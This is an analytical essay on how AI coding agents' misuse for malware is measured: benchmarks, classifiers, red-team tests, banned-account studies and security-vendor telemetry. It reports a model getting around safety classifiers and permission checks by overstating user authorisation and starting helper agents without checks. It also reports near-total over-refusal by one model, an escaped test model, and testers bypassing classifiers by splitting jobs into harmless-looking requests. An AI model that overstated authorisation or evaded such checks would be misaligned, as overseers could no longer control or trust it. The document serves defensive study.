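Academic researchers were testing coding agents for misuse before system cards covered the subject in much detail. Guo and colleagues published an early benchmark, RedCode, in 2024. One part gave agents more than 4,000 risky operations to carry out in an isolated environment, some written as code and others described in ordinary language. The other used 160 prompts requesting harmful software. Agents refused less often when the operation was described in ordinary language, and the stronger models wrote more effective harmful programs. The models tested are now obsolete, but grading the programs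 that agents write is still a problem in newer tests.

A language model can read a program written by an AI agent and judge whether it is malicious. This is a reasonable test of the agent's willingness to write malware, since an agent that writes broken ransomware on request has still agreed to write ransomware. It measures danger poorly, because the program may fail to start because of an error, or an ordinary antivirus product may delete it at once. The model can also miss a dangerous program, since remote-control software looks much the same whether a technician or a thief installs it.

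Researchers can instead run the program in an isolated environment and check the outcome. A success shows that the program works there, but it may still fail on a victim's computer, which has different software and its own defences. Unless the researchers record refusals separately, a failure could mean either that the model refused or that it tried and did not succeed, as in the desktop tests.

In one Anthropic evaluation of its safeguards, another AI model plays the attacker. It can call the protected model up to 400 times and finds out after each call whether the safeguards blocked it. Its tasks include ransomware, large-scale data theft and programs that copy themselves. An attempt succeeds only if an automated check confirms that the program did what the task required. Fable 5.1 resisted these attacks about as well as Fable 5.

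The same card gives a clear example of a model refusing to use a harmful ability. Anthropic tested whether a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which had reduced training in refusing harmful requests, could run deceptive political campaigns across simulated social media. The agent had to create accounts, post messages and recover from platform bans, all of which someone advertising infected software might also want it to do. At the highest difficulty, the variant's median scores in the two scenarios were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32. The versions with full training refused to take part. AI models played the audience, so the scores do not show how many people the campaigns would have fooled.

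Some tests also measure how well a model can write exploits, which are code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner has not allowed. Attackers can use an exploit to install malware without asking the victim to run a file. In a test based on known flaws in an older version of the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 runs, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. The test ran with the model's cyber safeguards off and without some of the browser's defences. A member of the public who made the same request to Fable 5.1 would first have to get past its safeguards.

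### The UK institute's network test

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents could break into a whole simulated company network, called Zero Energy. It had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts with no human help. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's own report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026).

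Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of ability under the test's conditions. An agent that succeeded only 78% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries. It is less certain that the conditions resemble a real attack. No security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the agents more access at the start than the institute had intended. A defended company might notice an intrusion that takes several hours.

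The institute also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show how often the public version would refuse requests to break into a network. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard release of that earlier model refuses more advanced security tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw.

In 2024, a user who got past an agent's refusals often found that the agent could not finish the job. In the test, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a hardened network for the price of a cheap phone, so a safeguard that lets through one skilled attacker in a thousand may now allow more harm than one that let through many attackers in 2024.

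### Classifiers that block requests

A classifier in this setting is a separate program that examines the traffic to and from a model and decides whether to block it. Anthropic uses two stages for cybersecurity. A small program called a probe first examines the model's internal activity and flags anything that seems related to cyberattacks. A second language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. The probe uses little enough compute to run on every conversation, so the company needs the second model, which uses more, only for a small part of the traffic.

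When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, most of Anthropic's products have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, respond instead, and it may refuse or help. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does, because the classifiers intervened consistently in all its tests of cyber ability. This kind of safeguard limits the help an attacker can get but may not prevent it entirely.

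If the model and the classifier must both fail before a malicious request gets full help, then

share that gets full help = share the model accepts × share of accepted requests that the classifier misses

If the model accepts 9.7% of malicious requests, as Mythos 5.1 did in the coding test, and the classifier misses a hypothetical 1% of those, about one malicious request in 1,000 would get through. A classifier's average error rate may understate the risk, because a request that hides its purpose well enough to persuade the model is also more likely to deceive the classifier.

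In Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top of the scale. A perfect result on a fixed set shows that the classifier recognises the cases its makers thought of. It says less about a person who keeps changing the request, so Anthropic also hired outside testers:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to obtain exploits for publicly known flaws. It never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
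- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts, some of them automated, and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask for help with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible failures. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only work its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that were each permitted and had not revealed the overall goal. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, and in each case a second, less capable AI model supplied the critical parts.

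These four cases show how harmless requests can add up to a harmful result. Anthropic argues that the testers gained little from them, because it expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If the weaker models can do the whole job alone, the failures add almost nothing to the risk. Anthropic's expectation could be tested, but the card reports no results from such a comparison.

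Unlike all these testers, real attackers have no time limit. Fable 5 had been an example of this problem a few months earlier. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak technique, and that the model returned in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is for a known technique and does not show how well the classifier handles new ones.

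Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The company ranks jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. A critical jailbreak is serious on all four counts. Anthropic says it has found none for Fable 5 either, so the episode shows that a technique can alarm a government without reaching that level.

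While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with others in which the model started helper agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. The company found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. That finding is more reassuring about the model's motives than about misuse, because a malicious user also wants an agent that finishes the task.

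Classifiers also block legitimate work. Testers at Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of their biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic has since loosened the rules and lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the readable form of a program, because the people who have a program's source code are usually its developers. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, although some legitimate researchers work that way. They block less defensive work on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, but more than on Opus 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin than for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

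### What happens when one layer fails

A model with several layers of protection can pass tests of the whole system even when one layer is not working. SecureBio, a research non-profit that studies biological risks, reports an example from its own field in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It tested several versions of the model on requests for help evading the checks meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous material. With all production safeguards on, the model always refused. But when OpenAI turned off the classifiers in an early version, the model rarely refused. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused in this setting.

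SecureBio told OpenAI, and before the public release on November 17, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. If the testers had seen only the finished product, they would have had no reason to suspect a problem, and users would have had one layer of protection where OpenAI intended two. The result does not apply to malware, but malware safeguards can be tested the same way. A system card would be more informative if it reported refusals for the model alone, the classifiers alone and both together on the same set of malicious coding requests.

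Testing each layer does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers. A first-tier model gives useful technical help with known kinds of attack but depends on people for large operations, while a second-tier model can run whole operations on its own and develop new methods. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the first tier and says it is getting closer to the second, but the definitions give no numerical boundary between them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises the same objection to the company's biology tests. He asks what score would have been high enough to trigger the next threshold, since the scores rise with each model. He still agrees with Anthropic's decision in that case.

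### Account bans and verified access

Refusals and classifiers deal with one request or conversation at a time. A company can also close the account of someone who keeps making malicious requests, which makes repeated attempts harder. But the company has to notice the pattern first, and a banned user may open another account or move to another company's model. The effect of a ban on later misuse is also hard to measure, because the company can no longer see what the user does.

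Identity checks can also loosen restrictions for people with a legitimate need, an approach called verified access. Anthropic invites organisations doing defensive security work to apply for access to Mythos. OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first, then widen defensive use through a scheme called Daybreak Blue. Such schemes let a company set strict rules for the public without denying the same tools to every hospital and software developer.

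There is good evidence that verified access helps defenders. In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol solved far more hacking exercises after the account passed OpenAI's identity check, though the check may not explain the whole rise. The study did not examine whether the check would keep out an impostor. It is easier to verify who someone is than what they intend, and anyone who steals an approved account gets its privileges. Small organisations may also find it harder to qualify, though they often have the weakest defences.

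OpenAI says that retrospective tests lead it to believe the safeguards on its public products at the time would together have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an unreleased model escaped from a test. If so, a company may protect the version it sells and still be exposed through versions that its own researchers use without those safeguards.

### Removing attack material from training

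Classifiers and account checks don't change what a model can do. A developer can instead remove material from the training data to try to keep the model from learning how to attack computers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33%.

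The removal doubled the new model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The model still gained 48 points on its predecessor, compared with the 57.5 it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot offset about a sixth of the increase. The old model would have better protected a user concerned about misuse because it was much less capable, even though it had no special treatment of this kind in the comparison.

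A likely reason is that hacking depends on general skills. An agent that can read unfamiliar code, find a mistake and test a theory about it can do much of an attacker's work without having studied attacks. Removing all the material that teaches those skills would leave the agent no longer useful for programming. The ability to distribute malware may be even harder to remove, because writing a persuasive advertisement and uploading a file are not specialised skills.

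Removal also affects defenders. People who analyse malware need a model that knows how malware works, but knowledge missing from the weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model) is missing for every user. An attacker may be able to supply some of that knowledge by giving the agent documents to read, and the hacking score does not measure how much of the effect of removal would survive this. The main advantage of removal is that it stays in the model even when the company no longer controls the computer running it.

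### Models that anyone can download

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public on November 4, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Anyone who downloads the model can run it on a private computer with any scaffold they choose. Their requests do not pass through the developer's classifiers, and they need neither proof of identity nor an account that could be closed. Someone who rents the model from an online service faces only whatever restrictions the service applies.

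Downloaded weights do retain a model's refusals, since these result from training. However, a user can weaken them with further training, which customers of a closed model can do only as far as the company permits. A published refusal rate for an open-weight model therefore describes the copy the developer released, which may not be the copy an attacker uses. Mistakes are also harder to correct in open-weight models. After the July episode, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that applied to everyone who used the model through its servers. Moonshot cannot change or recall model files that people have already saved.

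The same lack of control is also part of the case for releasing weights. Hugging Face's staff used GLM 5.2 to analyse the attack on their systems after a commercial model declined to help. An organisation that runs a model itself can also examine confidential records without sending them to another company, and it does not risk losing access during an emergency. These benefits are greatest for defenders with the staff and equipment to run a large model.

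Open weights also make research possible. They let Rodríguez and colleagues control the exact instructions and tools when comparing chat and agent refusals in eight models, and examine the models' internals to study how refusal changes. Outsiders who use a closed model may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* argues that openness can improve safety because it allows independent scrutiny and lets many groups develop protections.

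Counting refusals can't settle the argument over open release, because the added danger depends on what attackers could already do with other models, and the added benefit depends on what defenders would otherwise lack. A weak open-weight model adds little of either, but the first one that could break into a hardened network would add a great deal of both. Attackers might benefit sooner than defenders, because organisations often take months to repair known flaws.

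Protections on closed models can still be worthwhile when open models are catching up. They delay unsupervised public use of a new ability, which gives defenders with verified access time to find and fix flaws. The length of this delay is uncertain. Kimi's score rose from 33% to 81% between one model and its successor, after an attempt to hold it down, which suggests that the delay could be short.

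## What banned accounts show about misuse

Researchers write the requests used in tests, whereas the requests from banned accounts came from users, some of whom were preparing real attacks. Most published records of bans are case studies that each cover a few accounts. In June 2026, Anthropic counted the activities of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

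### How Anthropic classified the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. Guru and colleagues summarized what each account had done, then matched the summary to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are attackers' aims at different stages, such as getting into a network or removing stolen data. For example, an account whose summary described writing a password-stealing program and disguising it from antivirus software would count under both malware development and obfuscation.

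The analysis of banned accounts produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 different techniques per account, so an observation probably means that one account used one technique at least once. If so, a user who asked for one malicious program and a user who asked for 50 would each add one observation for malware development, and the total reflects the variety of the misuse more than its amount.

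Matching a summary to a catalogue also takes judgment, and Guru and colleagues do not report how often two people would match the same summary the same way.

### Mostly preparation

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security tools | 54.9% |
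| Moving through a compromised network | 6.5% |

The figure for malware development represents 560 accounts, and the figure for moving through a network represents 54. The examples of malware development that Guru and colleagues give include custom scripts and tools for managing many online accounts automatically, so the category is broader than its name suggests. An account management tool doesn't infect computers, but it could help someone advertise malware under many names.

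ATT&CK has no single category for malware distribution, because hosting a file, advertising it and persuading someone to open it fall under different techniques. Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or deliver malware, is the closest activity for which the study reports a trend. It fell by 8.6% between the two halves of the year.

Four tactics from the later stages of an attack (moving through a network, gaining higher privileges, removing data and causing damage) made up only 8.7% of all observations. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more to prepare than to work inside a victim's network. Part of the difference may arise because Anthropic has no record of the later stages when someone copies a finished program and runs it by hand.

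Of the accounts studied, 80% misused Claude Code, so most of these users had an agent that could write and run programs. The share among all malicious users could be lower, because a coding agent's records include files and commands as well as conversation, which probably makes them more likely to have enough detail for the study. People who used Claude Code did not have significantly different risk scores from people who used the chat interface or connected to the model directly.

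The 80% figure does not show how much the agents did without help. ATT&CK lists techniques but has no entry for an agent that chooses and carries out a series of them on its own. For this reason, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 looked ordinary by its count of 30 techniques, even though it received the highest possible risk score.

### A risk score that adds

That score, the AI Risk Enablement Score, runs from 0 to 100. It is the additive score introduced earlier, and its three parts are the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the observed or potential impact. The conventional formula is a product:

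risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

In an invented example, a skilled criminal has built working spyware with a model's help but has no known victims, while an amateur has written a crude program with little help and infected thousands of computers. An analyst rates each part of each case from 0 to 1 and weights the parts equally.

| | Skilled criminal, no known victim | Amateur, thousands of victims |
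|---|---|---|
| Threat profile | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Model's contribution | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Observed impact | 0 | 1 |
| Score by multiplying | 0 | 6 |
| Score by adding | 50 | 50 |

Multiplication gives the criminal's account a score of zero, so an investigator working down the list from the top would reach it last. Addition gives it 50, which is high enough to attract attention, but the amateur's account also gets 50. The two accounts tie because the score ranks concern rather than harm done, even though the criminal's program has harmed thousands of people and the amateur's has harmed nobody as far as anyone knows.

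The criminal's score is zero only because the analyst treats "no known victim" as "no impact". If the analyst instead put the expected impact at 0.1, the score would be 5.6 (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 100), close to the amateur's 6. But an AI company has little basis for such an estimate once the program has left its servers. Anthropic's version includes potential impact, so it involves some of the same guesswork.

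### The rise in riskier accounts

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is becoming more dangerous. The first conclusion does not follow, because the share can rise while the number of attackers stays the same or falls.

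The second conclusion is more plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Suppose 8,000 low-risk and 2,000 riskier users misuse a model in each half of a year, and the company always catches and bans 10% of the low-risk ones. If it catches 20% of the riskier users in the first half, they make up 400 of 1,200 bans, or 33%. If it catches 50% of them in the second half, they make up 1,000 of 1,800, or 56%. These figures would nearly match Anthropic's, even though the users had not changed.

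More generally, detection alone could explain the whole rise only if Anthropic became about two and a half times as good at catching riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones:

(56.1 ÷ 43.9) ÷ (33.5 ÷ 66.5) ≈ 2.5

Detection would have had to improve a lot from one half-year to the next to explain the whole change, so it probably explains only part of it. But the risk score is based partly on information from Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a more sensitive classifier could both catch more of the riskier accounts and raise the score for behaviour that had not changed.

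The types of activity also changed. Searches for valid user accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9% and automated removal of data by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12%. People who ask for help with the first two have usually already broken in, so the figures are consistent with a real move towards live attacks. However, the figures come from the same selected accounts, and it is unclear from the study whether they are relative changes or percentage points.

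The 54 accounts that sought help with moving through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues call such requests the best single marker of a high-risk user. The scoring may have produced part of the difference, because they also describe moving through a network as one of the activities that carry the most weight in the score. They guarded against a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score before correlating it with the remaining parts. The correlation was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in those parts.

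Anthropic has since adjusted its classifiers to look for the behaviour that the study linked to high scores, so a repeat of the study would probably find a larger share of high-risk accounts even if misuse stayed the same.

### Accounts and requests outside the study

The 832 accounts are "just a subset" of those banned during the year, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to map. This selection probably favours long and varied misuse over a single request for a malicious program, and makes the median of 16 techniques a poor guide to the typical offender.

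The study includes only misuse that Anthropic detected. People who hide their purpose well, or who split a job into harmless-looking requests, are the hardest to catch and may also be the most capable, but the study cannot show how common they are.

It also doesn't give the total number of requests, so readers can't calculate a refusal rate from it. The 560 banned accounts that sought help with malware would be consistent with Claude refusing nearly all of a million malware requests, or hardly any of a few thousand.

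One group of attackers could appear in a company's records as several accounts. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group published in May 2026, describes attackers who register accounts automatically and replace them as they go.

A ban shows that a safeguard eventually worked, but the user may already have received help. An account that used 16 techniques was probably not banned at its first malicious request, though a single request can involve several. A user who is refused some requests may still get help with others. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an influence campaign the company stopped, in which ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote other posts that the operators published. For malware, it would be useful to know how much of a working program users had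 obtained before the ban, but Guru and colleagues do not report this.

Anthropic chose the accounts, wrote the summaries, designed the score and applied it. The company has a reason to emphasise the danger, since that makes its investigators look effective and its models powerful. It also has a reason to play the danger down, since customers and regulators may blame it for the misuse. Verizon, a telecommunications company, included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied that analysis too. It would be a better check if an outside team scored a sample of the same accounts without seeing Anthropic's ratings.

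Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* summarises the study accurately, but the study does not establish the headline's claim. The least skilled users covered about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. AI might have narrowed this gap, but the study has no comparison group of unskilled attackers without AI. A request for help with an advanced technique also does not show that the attack succeeded.

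### Malware in OpenAI's reports

OpenAI publishes case studies, so its reports give more detail about individual groups and fewer statistics. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), one of two case studies with that title, describes accounts that apparently belonged to Russian-speaking criminals. The users tried to develop a remote-access trojan, a program that secretly gives an attacker control of a computer, and programs for stealing passwords with ChatGPT's help. They posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such criminals, which helped OpenAI identify them.

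In the other case study, OpenAI describes Korean-language accounts whose users sought help with malware and with the systems that control infected computers. Some details overlapped with a security company's earlier report on an espionage campaign against foreign embassies and other diplomatic missions in South Korea. The overlap suggests a link between the users and this type of attack on real targets, but it does not show that code from ChatGPT ran on any victim's computer.

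The case closest to malware distribution is OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025). A Russian-speaking user got help with writing Windows malware, fixing errors in it and setting up the servers to control it. The operation centred on an infected version of a "crosshair" tool, which video game players use to put an aiming mark on the screen. The case has the main elements of the threat described at the start: a user with a malicious purpose, a model that helped build the program, and a pretext for getting strangers to run it. But the user was working with a chatbot rather than an agent, and the help OpenAI lists was with making and controlling the malware, not distributing it.

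Those cases date from June and October 2025. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, has eight case studies, covering scams, influence operations and the targeting of individuals. The June report covers two influence campaigns. The October report covers Russian and Iranian propaganda, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI selects the cases it publishes, and the Anthropic data show plenty of demand for malware over much of the same period, so these reports don't show that people had stopped asking ChatGPT for it.

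The June report is still relevant to malware distribution because the operators it describes asked for code to automate logging in and managing interactions on several social networks, which someone advertising infected software might also want. OpenAI found that most of the campaigns drew little or no engagement. It could check this because the posts were public, but such a check is seldom possible with malware.

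Each company also sees only the part of an attack that uses its own models. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI notes that more of the groups it stops appear to use several companies' models. If a group writes its malware with one model and its advertisements with another, neither company's record contains the whole plan, and each part may look less serious than it is.

### Malware in Google's reports

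Google has a broader view because it combines evidence of Gemini misuse with its own threat research and the work of its Mandiant business, which investigates break-ins. It can start from a suspicious account or from malware found in an attack, which it can check for signs of AI use.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that attackers had moved from using AI to save time to deploying malware that calls on a model while it runs. One later example is PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and receives instructions on where to tap. Because the malware itself sends the requests, a refusal or a closed account could disable part of it even after it has reached its victims. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY and found no apps containing it in Google's official app store.

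The May 2026 report also covers CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, two malware families used against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain a lot of pointless code, which Google believes a language model wrote to hide the harmful part. In CANFAIL, comments label certain blocks as doing nothing. Google found these programs in real attacks, so they are better evidence of harm than a banned account, though weaker evidence about refusals, because finished code does not show which model wrote it or how many requests were refused first.

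The report describes an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing servers. Criminals planned to use it against many targets, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google has high confidence that they used AI, partly because the code had textbook-style explanations and an invented severity rating, but it does not believe they used Gemini. The case would therefore not appear in Gemini's misuse records. Looking for signs of AI use in code is also more likely to catch careless attackers, since anyone who tidied up the code would have removed much of the evidence.

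### Faster attacks or new abilities

The companies describe AI's effect on attackers differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to work faster and do not get new offensive abilities from its models. In February 2026, Google also reported productivity gains, including in malware development. Anthropic's summary of its 832 accounts goes further, concluding that AI can now do work inside a compromised network for people who lack the skill to do it themselves.

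OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions are compatible, because OpenAI's is about whether models add new kinds of attack and Anthropic's is about who can carry attacks out. Ransomware has existed for decades, so a model that helps a novice make it adds no new kind of attack, but it may add one more person who can carry out a known one. The number of victims usually depends more on who can carry out attacks than on whether the attacks are new.

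OpenAI's conclusion is also more than a year old, and it covers only OpenAI's models. Google's case of the unknown flaw is a counterexample from another model, if Google is right about the code. By September 2026, Google was reporting a campaign in which attackers used agents to take over a cloud computing account and then plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, said we can now assume that all attackers use AI and have benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. This is an expert's working assumption, which could not be confirmed by counting attackers.

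In November, Google raised its assessment again, to a stage at which AI models carry out several parts of an attack with at least one person involved. Mancini (2026) reports in *Google*, an article for The Hill, that Hultquist also said these attacks don't depend on groundbreaking methods. They mostly exploit known problems that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. Google's announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes its own AI defence product. That is a reason to give more weight to the specific cases than to the slogan, though it does not make the findings wrong.

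None of these reports compares attackers who had a model with similar attackers who did not, so they cannot show how much of the damage would have happened without the model. A model could still increase losses by making attackers faster, even if it gave them no new abilities. If a group can prepare ten times as many attacks in a month and each has the same chance of success as before, it should expect ten times as many successes. The gain would be smaller if the group ran out of easy targets or if defenders noticed the repetition.

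## How much AI-linked malware reaches computers in use

AI companies' misuse records seldom show whether a malicious program reached anyone, but security companies' telemetry can. Most of the figures security companies publish are counts of samples. A sample is one distinct file, which may exist only in a researcher's collection or may be on a million computers. An infection occurs when malware runs on someone's computer and does what its maker intended. A loss occurs if, for example, the owner then pays a ransom or has money stolen from a bank account. The number of samples can rise steeply while infections and losses stay the same, and one sample can do more damage than thousands of others.

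### Twelve files out of 405

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) provides the most direct measurement. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products to organisations. The team collected 405 samples from its own malware-analysis service, published research and VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. It included samples with any link to AI, such as code partly written by a model or malware that calls a model while running. Some samples qualified only because they had "ChatGPT" in the file name.

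Unit 42 then searched for these files in records from customers' computers, leaving out test accounts. It found 12 of the 405, or 3.0%, on computers in three countries. It found 15 to 20 of the 405, about 4%, in separate records of files that customers' firewalls and computers had sent in for analysis.

The largest group among the other 97% is code that researchers wrote to demonstrate a technique. Some of it is ransomware that directs payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could collect the money. Many of these programs can attack only the machine they run on or a private network. The second group comes from security teams that upload known malware to test their own defences, often sending the same file several times during office hours in one time zone. The third group is ordinary malware labelled with the name of an AI product to attract downloads. Unit 42 acknowledges that these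 files are a real threat to people who download them.

Palo Alto Networks states that its products detected and blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. The published details support this claim better for some files than for others. Unit 42 reports that every attempt to run the most widespread file, a fake recipe application, failed on protected computers. It reports an alert for every ransomware variant in the set that ran, but an alert means only that the product detected the program, not necessarily that it stopped the program before any damage.

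### What the 3% depends on

The 12 files belong to five kinds of malware, and their links to AI differ a great deal.

| Malware | Files | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Several researchers believe a model helped write it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe application | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a fake AI application |
| Oyster, disguised as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write this kind of delivery code |
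| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through a chain of programs that used AI |
| Fake component of a security product | 1 | Arrived in campaigns with AI-themed bait |

Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight, and the total of 12 files requires eight. Two-thirds of the files are therefore FunkSec, which is only one of the five kinds of malware. It is the only kind for which Unit 42 cites an assessment that a model wrote part of the malware itself. Unit 42 also says that someone produced seven versions in six days and that this pace suggests help from AI. The pace is weak evidence, because programmers routinely rebuild a program several times a day after small changes.

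The number of samples is a poor measure of how many people were affected. Recipe Lister, one of the 12 samples, appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. The alerts do not measure victims either, because one computer can produce many of them and Unit 42 reports that the program never ran successfully. On unprotected computers, the same file could have infected many people's machines and still counted as one sample.

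The percentage also depends on how many harmless files are in the collection. If researchers had uploaded another 405 demonstration programs, the share would have halved to 1.5%, but customers would have faced the same danger. Although a low percentage is good evidence that public collections contain a lot of research code, it doesn't reliably show that AI-linked attacks are rare. A better measure would be the share of all malware on customers' computers that has a link to AI, which Unit 42 does not report.

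The search method could miss malware as well. Unit 42 identified each file by its hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's exact contents, so the search would not have found even a slightly altered copy of one of the 405 samples. It also could not find malware that nobody had recognised as AI-linked.

The data also exclude home users and organisations with other security products. This gap matters most for the files with AI brand names, because many people download AI applications at home. Unit 42 writes that about 97% of the samples exist only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, the isolated environments where researchers run suspicious files. Its data support only its narrower statement that it found no evidence of those files reaching a customer.

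Unit 42 published its data in August 2026, but the records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, before much of the improvement in agents described above. Unit 42 does not say when the 405 samples first appeared. Any that appeared after June 2025 could not be in the records, and including them would have lowered the percentage.

*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a newer delivery route, in which malware is hidden in add-ons for an AI agent. The add-ons target the victims' own agents, so this malware could spread even if every model refused to write it. The figure of 575 counts add-ons, each of which could have had thousands of users or none.

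### Files without antivirus signatures

A 2026 analysis by Arctic Wolf, another security company, seems more alarming. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the company collected 22,331 files from several malware repositories that matched its rules for signs of AI. Signature-based antivirus products had not detected 39% of the files, or about 8,700, at the time of collection. These products compare files with patterns from known malware, so they can miss new programs.

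Some of the rules look for strong evidence of AI use, such as citation markers that a chatbot's web search had left in the code, but others rely on much weaker signs. A rule for emoji in scripts accounted for 30% of the matches, and a more general emoji rule for another 9%. People also put emoji in code, and Arctic Wolf gives no error rate for its rules, so some of the files may have nothing to do with AI. The rules also miss AI-written code that somebody has tidied. The analysts examined 92 of the files by hand, but they chose them for variety, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for the rest.

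A file with no detections could be effective new malware or a program that doesn't work. Some of the samples Arctic Wolf examined failed as soon as they started because they tried to load a component that does not exist in their programming language. Antivirus companies have little reason to write a signature for a program like that.

Criminals could also avoid antivirus signatures long before they had chatbots. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines the trade in crypters, programs that disguise malware from antivirus products, on a Russian-language criminal forum. It draws on 2,949 posts about crypters, written between January 2020 and August 2025 and extracted from about a million posts. Sellers offered crypters as a service and updated the disguise, sometimes daily, as antivirus companies caught up. The lack of a matching signature therefore does not show that AI helped a file avoid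 detection.

Arctic Wolf links a surge in AI-assisted malware to DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese model released on January 20, 2025. It counted 155 files in February and 1,441 in March. But the data begin after the model's release, so there are no earlier months to compare, and the February count may be low because collection had only just started. The monthly counts total 11,204 files from March to August 2025 and 10,547 from September to February 2026. The company warns that these counts are incomplete, but they do not suggest that output kept growing after March as models improved.

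Only 1.4% of the files, roughly 310, were linked to known targeted attacks, known threat actors or financially motivated cybercriminal groups. Arctic Wolf attributes the rest to unknown or less skilled people, but the unknown people may include skilled attackers whom analysts failed to identify. Arctic Wolf notes that AI makes identification harder, because code from the same model looks similar whoever asked for it. The 1.4% is therefore best read as a minimum for the share that came from established attackers.

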